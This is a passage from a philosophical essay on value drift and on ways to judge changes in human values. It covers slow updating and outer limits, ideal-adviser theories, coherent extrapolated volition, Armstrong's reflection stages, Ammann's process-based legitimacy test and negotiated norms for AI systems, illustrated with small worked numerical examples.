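The first commenter's worry also remains, because *p* may change. Progress depends on people's willingness to look for their mistakes and listen to those they harm. If drift weakens that willingness, *p* will shrink and may become negative, and the sums above will greatly understate the danger.

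### Limits, slow updating and ways back

Several rules fall between using a fixed reference and using a moving one. To compare them, suppose each step would move values one unit in the same direction, and people shorten or refuse any step that would break their rule. At each step, the running average in the table moves a tenth of the way toward current values.

| Rule | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 1,000 steps |
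|---|---|---|
| Stay within 1 unit of the previous values | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stay within 5 units of a running average | About 53 | About 500 |
| Stay within 20 units of the original values | 20 | 20 |

Slow updating roughly halves the speed of change but sets no limit on the total change. This helps if people use the extra time to study what has happened, as Kaarel hopes they would with human enhancement. If they don't, they end up with the same values, only later. Slow updating also delays good changes as much as bad ones, and abolishing slavery fifty years later would have been terrible for the people enslaved.

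An outer limit prevents unlimited drift, but somebody has to choose it at the start, when people know least about what lies beyond it. A limit on every value would have preserved coverture. It seems better to protect only a few things that people with very different moral outlooks would want to keep, such as human survival and the freedom to criticise and reverse a change, and to let other values change. Rizzo and Whitman's list of ways to cope with slippery slopes includes arbitrary stopping rules and supermajority requirements. People can still remove a limit protected by a supermajority requirement once enough of their values have changed, but more of them have to agree than under a simple majority.

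The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests another compromise, in which an individual gives some weight to their past, present and expected future values. A woman deciding whether to have children might consider both what she wants now and what she would want as a mother. This is harder to apply to humanity, because the choice determines which future people will exist to be consulted. If future people's values count simply because they will hold them, parents could justify almost any modification by making sure their descendants approve of it.

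If a change is reversible, people can try it without knowing in advance whether it is good, but only if someone remains who would want to undo it. The Gandhi who has taken fifty pills might have an antidote in his pocket and see no reason to swallow it. Kaarel's proposal for a single mind addresses this by keeping an earlier version to examine the new one. The nearest equivalent for a population would be to let some communities wait a generation before adopting each modification, and to require their consent before everyone else takes the next step.

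Those communities' own culture would change over time, and they might come to depend on the people they were supposed to judge. They would also need enough power to make a refusal effective, which would be difficult if the modification made everyone else much more capable. Still, they could compare the two ways of life while both existed and report a loss that the modified people no longer felt.

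## Judging changes by reflection or by process

Communities that waited before adopting a modification could report what everyone else had lost. But the modified people might answer that they don't miss it, and someone would have to decide who was right. Always siding with the people whose values hadn't changed would have preserved coverture, the legal doctrine that subsumed a wife's rights under her husband's. It might be better to judge a change by what people would want if they thought about it properly, or by how it came about.

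### Values that nobody holds yet

In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis defended a dispositional theory of value, which defines values by how people would respond under ideal conditions. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, explains that under this theory your values are the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and thought about them as clearly as you could. The theory refers to wanting to want because people have desires they would rather be without, as a smoker may want a cigarette but wish he didn't.

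On this theory, people can have values that have never occurred to them. A man who has heard only marching bands may not want to hear a string quartet. If he would want to love quartets once he knew them well, they are already a value for him. Bostrom uses the theory to defend exploring ways of life that would require much greater mental powers than ours. Chimpanzees can't understand human philosophy or the subtleties of human friendship, and humans may be equally unable to imagine some excellent ways of living. Bostrom concludes that we could pursue these without giving up our current values, because they may already be among those values.

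This somewhat reduces reliance on the baseline premise, since people's present opinions could be badly wrong while their dispositions pointed to something better. But the dispositions are still those of present people. If the raiders in the earlier example would want to love cruelty even after thinking as clearly as possible, then cruelty is a value for them. Changing people's dispositions would also change what counts as a value for them, and the theory leaves open whether to judge the result by the old dispositions or the new ones.

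It is also hard to apply. Bostrom says we may lack the senses or other faculties needed to become acquainted with some posthuman values. Suppose a surgeon gives a woman a sense like a bat's sonar, and she comes to love listening to the shapes of rooms. The operation may have let her discover a value she already had, or it may have given her a new disposition, as heroin does to an addict, and her delight would be the same either way. Bostrom recommends exploring in small, careful steps, and suggests that adding abilities threatens a person's identity less than removing them. This gives some reason to think she is still the same person, but it doesn't show whether she discovered the value or acquired it.

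Vaccari (2019) argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman* that the case for becoming posthuman needs moral continuity between humans and their successors, and that attempts to secure this continuity fail. He concludes that posthumanity has no moral force as an ideal. This conclusion seems too strong for modest changes, since people often learn to love things they once found dull. It is more convincing for changes so large that nobody today could follow the reasons for them.

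### Advisers who know too much

Being fully informed can itself change what a person wants. A fully informed person would have no use for a map, for example, while an ignorant one might need it. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore suggested in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want, rather than what that version would want for itself. Views of this kind are called ideal-adviser theories.

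To give good advice, an ideal adviser would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside. David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could hold all this knowledge at once, because some experiences depend on not having had others. A farmer who has never thought of leaving her village has a kind of contentment that someone who remembers living in ten cities can't feel. Sobel added that such an adviser might see our lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

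Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that so much information could turn the adviser into a different sort of person, whose opinion we might have no reason to follow. A shy man's adviser, after experiencing a thousand lives, might no longer be shy and might recommend a career in politics. Keeping her shy would make her more like him, but someone would have to decide which of his traits she should keep. Anyone who hopes to replace present values with an adviser's therefore faces a trade-off. She may have to differ more from present people to correct more of their mistakes, but the more she differs, the harder it is to see why they should listen to her.

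### Coherent extrapolated volition, step by step

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea of better conditions to all of humanity. A very powerful AI would predict what people would wish for under those conditions and carry out those wishes. In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B.

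The proposal extends this reasoning through several clauses, and present people have some part in each.

| Clause | What the AI works out | What present people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | What they would want without their factual mistakes | Desires, such as Fred's wish for a diamond |
| "Thought faster" | What they would prefer after more and better thinking | Their ways of reasoning |
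| "Were more the people we wished we were" | What they would want without the motives they disown | The ideals that decide which motives to disown |
| "Had grown up farther together" | How they would influence one another | Their relationships, and their view of which influences are worth including |
| "Cohere rather than interfere" | Where their wishes agree | How strongly and consistently each person wants something |
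| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which desires should count at all | Their judgement of the method itself |

So present people are both the starting point for changes and the judges of what counts as an improvement. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of what Fred really wants. The hatred and the belief are both Fred's, but the belief takes priority because he endorses it. If he were proud of his hatred and ashamed of his scruples, the same clause would remove the scruples instead.

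Some people think humanity is too rotten for this to work. Yudkowsky replies that they are comparing humanity with something nicer that a human mind imagined, so human minds contain better standards than human conduct suggests. This is a good reply to someone who thinks people have no decent ideals, but it doesn't show that most people would choose those ideals over the others they hold.

Yudkowsky also offers three measures of how far to trust a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" is how much they contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard they would be to explain to the person as they are now. The person would readily agree with wishes at a short distance, would agree with those at a medium distance only after long education and argument, and would find those at a long distance incomprehensible. He thinks distant versions of ourselves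 should find it easier to forbid things than to command them. For example, if they would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make everyone eat them.

This rule limits how far we have to trust advisers unlike ourselves. But while writing the essay, Yudkowsky came to fear that a procedure built on compromise would be too hard to improve, and he decided that the rules about influence might not belong in the AI's starting procedure. He also describes the essay as already obsolete, so it is better read as a sketch than as a finished design.

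Someone also has to judge whether the process has worked. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and says that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects a good future to contain things that would horrify us too, so giving present people a veto could be a mistake. But he also doesn't want to start the AI without checking it. He considers using a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This judge would still have present values, and would be chosen for tolerance because other people with present values admire it.

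### Where reflection might end

Even without a mistake about the facts, reflection might lead somewhere terrible. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, describes himself changing in seven stages:

1. He wants to become more altruistic towards other people.
2. He becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. He sees no good reason to favour humans, and cares equally about all sentient creatures.
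4. He finds sentience hard to define, and extends his concern to everything alive.
5. Life is hard to define as well, so he decides to value all worthwhile things, including art.
6. He decides that there is beauty in everything, and values everything.
7. He notices that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

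Each version of Armstrong chooses to become the next, but the first rejects the last one's values. He doesn't count it in their favor that they developed from his own, because torture could also make him accept any values.

A commenter under the post objects that the first Armstrong shouldn't have a vote until he has gone through all the arguments. A white man in the eighteenth century might have rejected rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. This is a fair warning against judging an argument only by its conclusion. But the commenter also thinks the reasoning at these steps is bad, and it is, because unclear cases of "alive" don't make a rock as valuable as a dog.

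Another commenter raises a problem besides bad arguments. A human brain can't hold all the knowledge in the universe, so someone has to choose which information to give people and in what order. A hundred heartwarming stories might make a person care more about others, and a hundred stories of betrayal might make her care less. Suppose she hears the same two hundred stories in different orders, and her trust in people starts each time at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each kind story raises it by 0.1 and each cruel one lowers it by 0.1. Above 0.75 she dismisses cruel stories as exceptions, and below 0.25 she dismisses kind ones as propaganda. If she hears all the kind stories first, she ends at 1. If she hears all the cruel ones first, she ends at 0, and if they alternate, she ends at 0.5.

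In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Kaarel distinguishes the development that should happen from whatever is likely to happen. Kaarel thinks it plausible that making molecular squiggles was right all along only if we concluded that we should make them after understanding more, reflecting carefully and becoming better versions of ourselves. This is a good reply to the example of the stories, because someone who dismisses evidence that doesn't fit her view is reasoning badly, and her conclusions tell us little about her true values.

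But careful people who make no mistakes might still disagree. *Value systematization*, a post about how values become more coherent, describes people replacing many separate values with a few simpler and broader ones. They have to balance simplicity against "conservatism", or keeping the values they already have. Utilitarians care a great deal about simplicity, and so accept conclusions that most people reject. Suppose three people start with the same ten principles and each choose the set of principles with the lowest penalty, *wN* + *D*, where *N* is the number of principles, *D* is the distance from their present values, and *w* is the weight they put on simplicity. *D* would be 1.5 for four broader principles and 6 for a single principle of maximising welfare.

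| Weight on simplicity (*w*) | Penalty for keeping ten | Penalty for adopting four | Penalty for adopting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

The first person keeps all ten principles, the second adopts four, and the third becomes a utilitarian. They reach different conclusions because they disliked complicated principles to different degrees before they began to reflect, not because anyone ignored evidence or made an error in reasoning. Armstrong's stages look like an extreme case of the same preference, since he keeps removing boundaries that seem arbitrary.

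In a later post, *Would I think for ten thousand years?*, Armstrong distinguishes thinking that solves a particular problem from thinking that changes the thinker's values. He would be happier to have copies of himself spend a week on a theorem than to hand a decision to a copy that had thought about morality for ten thousand years. This is sensible, but solving problems such as what we owe to digital minds may require changing someone's values.

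### Whether people would agree

If individuals can end up with different values, so can humanity. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge as one of the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and shut down safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. These safeguards would prevent some disasters but leave the disputed questions unanswered.

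A comment under *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is more hopeful. It defends Nate Soares's claim that it shouldn't matter who carries out the process, because good reflection should reach the same outcome from many starting points (a "path-independent attractor-well"). The comment adds that the universe has room for people to live very different lives, and that most selfish wishes concern a person's own life, not how everyone else lives. But as in the earlier example of Ann's and Ben's galaxies, dividing resources settles conflicts of interest more easily than moral disputes.

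Agreement would not prove the answer right either. Armstrong suggests counting the endpoints. If a procedure takes a huge number of different starting values to only a few results, the procedure determines the outcome more than the starting values do. Another commenter replies that this convergence could be a sign of objective morality. Either might be true, since a good proof and a good brainwashing technique can both bring everyone to the same conclusion. We would need to examine the steps people went through to tell which explanation was correct.

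It is also uncertain which conditions are best for reflection. Some people would like humanity to deliberate in peace, free from military and economic rivalry. A commenter on *decoupling deliberation from competition* worries that people reason as well as they do only because competition has forced them to, and that without it their standards of evidence might decline or drift at random. If so, a long, peaceful reflection could be less reliable than a short one.

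Forethought, a research organisation, argues for letting AIs do some of the reflecting. It thinks that if AIs lock in something close to current human values, the world would probably miss almost all possible value, so any AIs that take over important decisions should be willing to revise their values through careful philosophy. This might avoid some human limits on knowledge and patience, but the choices about simplicity and what counts as careful philosophy would still come from the AIs' designers and training data.

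### How a change comes about

In 2023, the researcher Nora Ammann set out a different approach, judging a change in someone's values by how it happened. In one of her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He listens to records and goes to concerts for several weeks, and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz too, but only because she has joined a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members agree. Most people would think something was wrong with what happened to Elsa, whether or not loving jazz is good.

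Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate because he directed the process himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course at any time. Elsa's change is illegitimate on this view because the cult undermined her ability to do this, even if she was free when she first went along. Ammann also uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea that someone can have a reason to pursue a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Daniel's suspicion that jazz was worth the trouble is such a reason, and having one is how a person can rationally aim to acquire new values.

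Many cases fall somewhere in between. Finley, Ammann's third example, becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps showing him videos about it. Nobody drugs him and he can turn off the screen. But he didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the company makes money by holding his attention. Ammann regards this case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Her test requires no opinion on whether jazz is good, so people who disagree about values can still use it. A legitimate change can therefore be for the worse. If Daniel had been curious about cruelty instead, he might have read about it, practised it and come to love it just as freely. Good changes can also fail the test. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, but she fears that abandoning the requirement of legitimacy would have much worse results.

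The test also depends on some present values, because somebody has to decide what counts as pressure and how much freedom is enough. People in a society that admires obedience might think a young man should learn his values from his elders, and see Daniel's independent exploration as reckless. They would probably still object to drugging Elsa, so at least part of the standard has wide support.

Embryo selection is a harder case for Ammann's account because it gives a child her dispositions before she can direct anything, and nobody's existing values change. Upbringing raises a similar problem, and Ammann says her account needs testing against parenting and education. A natural extension would require parents to leave children able to question what they have been given. That would rule out selecting children who could never doubt their parents, but it would allow many other ways of shaping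 children.

*alignment is infinite* also describes the larger problem of alignment in terms of process. The goal is for things to go well as people keep finding better ways to think, perhaps through a good protocol for adopting them. The post suggests this task is probably endless. If so, no generation could write the final rules, and each would need to revise the ones it inherited.

### Standards that people could agree on

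A population can apply a similar idea by asking which rules its members would agree to. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in that role could negotiate. They reject the usual view that AI should satisfy people's preferences, because preferences can be incomplete, can change, and often fail to express what a person values. For instance, a pupil may want an AI tutor to write his essay, but pupils, parents and teachers might still agree that a tutor should help him write it himself.

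This approach doesn't require people to share the same ultimate values. A Catholic and a utilitarian could agree on how a tutor should behave even if they disagree about heaven. In 2025, Joel Leibo and colleagues saw this as a strength and argued against the assumption that rational people would eventually converge. They think societies hold together through norms that differ between communities and keep changing, and that AI should therefore fit the norms of the setting it works in.

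Negotiating every rule with everyone would take far too long, so Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach. A system could follow a familiar rule in ordinary cases and simulate the bargaining more fully in unusual or important ones. This is more practical, but it brings back some of the difficulties of reflection, because the system is again predicting what people would accept under conditions that never occurred.

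An actual agreement also depends on who takes part and how strong they are. Suppose two groups can share 100 units if they agree, but without a deal the stronger would get 40 and the weaker 10. If they split the gain of 50 equally, the stronger group ends with 65 and the weaker with 35. Both gain and neither has forced the other, but the result preserves the stronger group's initial advantage. An agreement among English husbands in 1800 would have kept coverture, and including their wives would have helped only if the wives were in a position to refuse. Farmed animals and future people can't negotiate at all, so someone has to decide whether to represent them and what they would say.

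Yudkowsky suggests a useful way to reduce bias towards one's own side. He imagines members of al-Qaeda who are building a powerful AI but fear that they may be mistaken about what to make it do, and asks what advice he would give them. He would want them not to trust their present opinions, and to take everyone's extrapolated wishes into account. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he follows it himself. This method works only between people who admit that they might be wrong, and Yudkowsky acknowledges this by imagining terrorists who are unusually cautious about their moral views.

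### A change that everyone welcomes

Suppose parents can choose embryos so that each generation recovers from bereavement in a fifth less time than the one before. The procedure is safe, free and voluntary, and nearly everyone uses it because they have seen how much suffering grief can cause. After ten generations, a widow who would once have mourned for a year recovers in under six weeks. She and everyone she knows are glad of this. Many people today would be uneasy, and might suspect that her generation loves less deeply.

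Reflection could correct any factual mistake behind that unease. If the widow's contemporaries nursed their dying husbands as devotedly as anyone does now, we would have less reason to doubt their love. But some people would still believe that a great love deserves a long grief, while others would see no point in the extra suffering. Coherent extrapolated volition might find no agreement between them. If the widow's contemporaries did the reflecting, they would probably approve, but their approval would come from the dispositions the procedure had given them. Reflection can't settle the case until someone decides whose dispositions to start from.

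The process seems acceptable at every step. The clinics told the truth, parents chose freely, and any generation could have gone back to having children who grieved for longer. The people living at any one time would also agree to allow it. So the change would probably be acceptable under an account based on legitimacy or agreement, whether later generations love as deeply as we do or hardly love at all. Such an account could be used to identify a loss only if some people still grieved in the old way and others had to listen to them. Requiring this would be wise, but we would require it because we think losing the ability to love deeply would matter, even if nobody missed it.

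Judging changes by reflection does not require present opinions to be right. People could be wrong about animals, punishment and digital minds, as long as their ideals are better than their conduct and they reason well enough to work out what those ideals imply. Judging them by process avoids having to know where values should end up, which is a great advantage when people disagree. It still requires a defensible view of what counts as force and who has a say, and it offers little protection if free people choose badly.

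The two standards can support each other to some extent. Nobody can calculate what humanity would want under ideal conditions, so actual people have to do the reflecting, and they are more likely to do it well if nobody is manipulating them and critics can speak. Reflection can also show that a procedure has left someone out. But both standards depend on people caring about evidence and being willing to hear objections. If a series of small changes weakened those traits, people could go on reflecting and reaching free agreements while becoming steadily worse at both.
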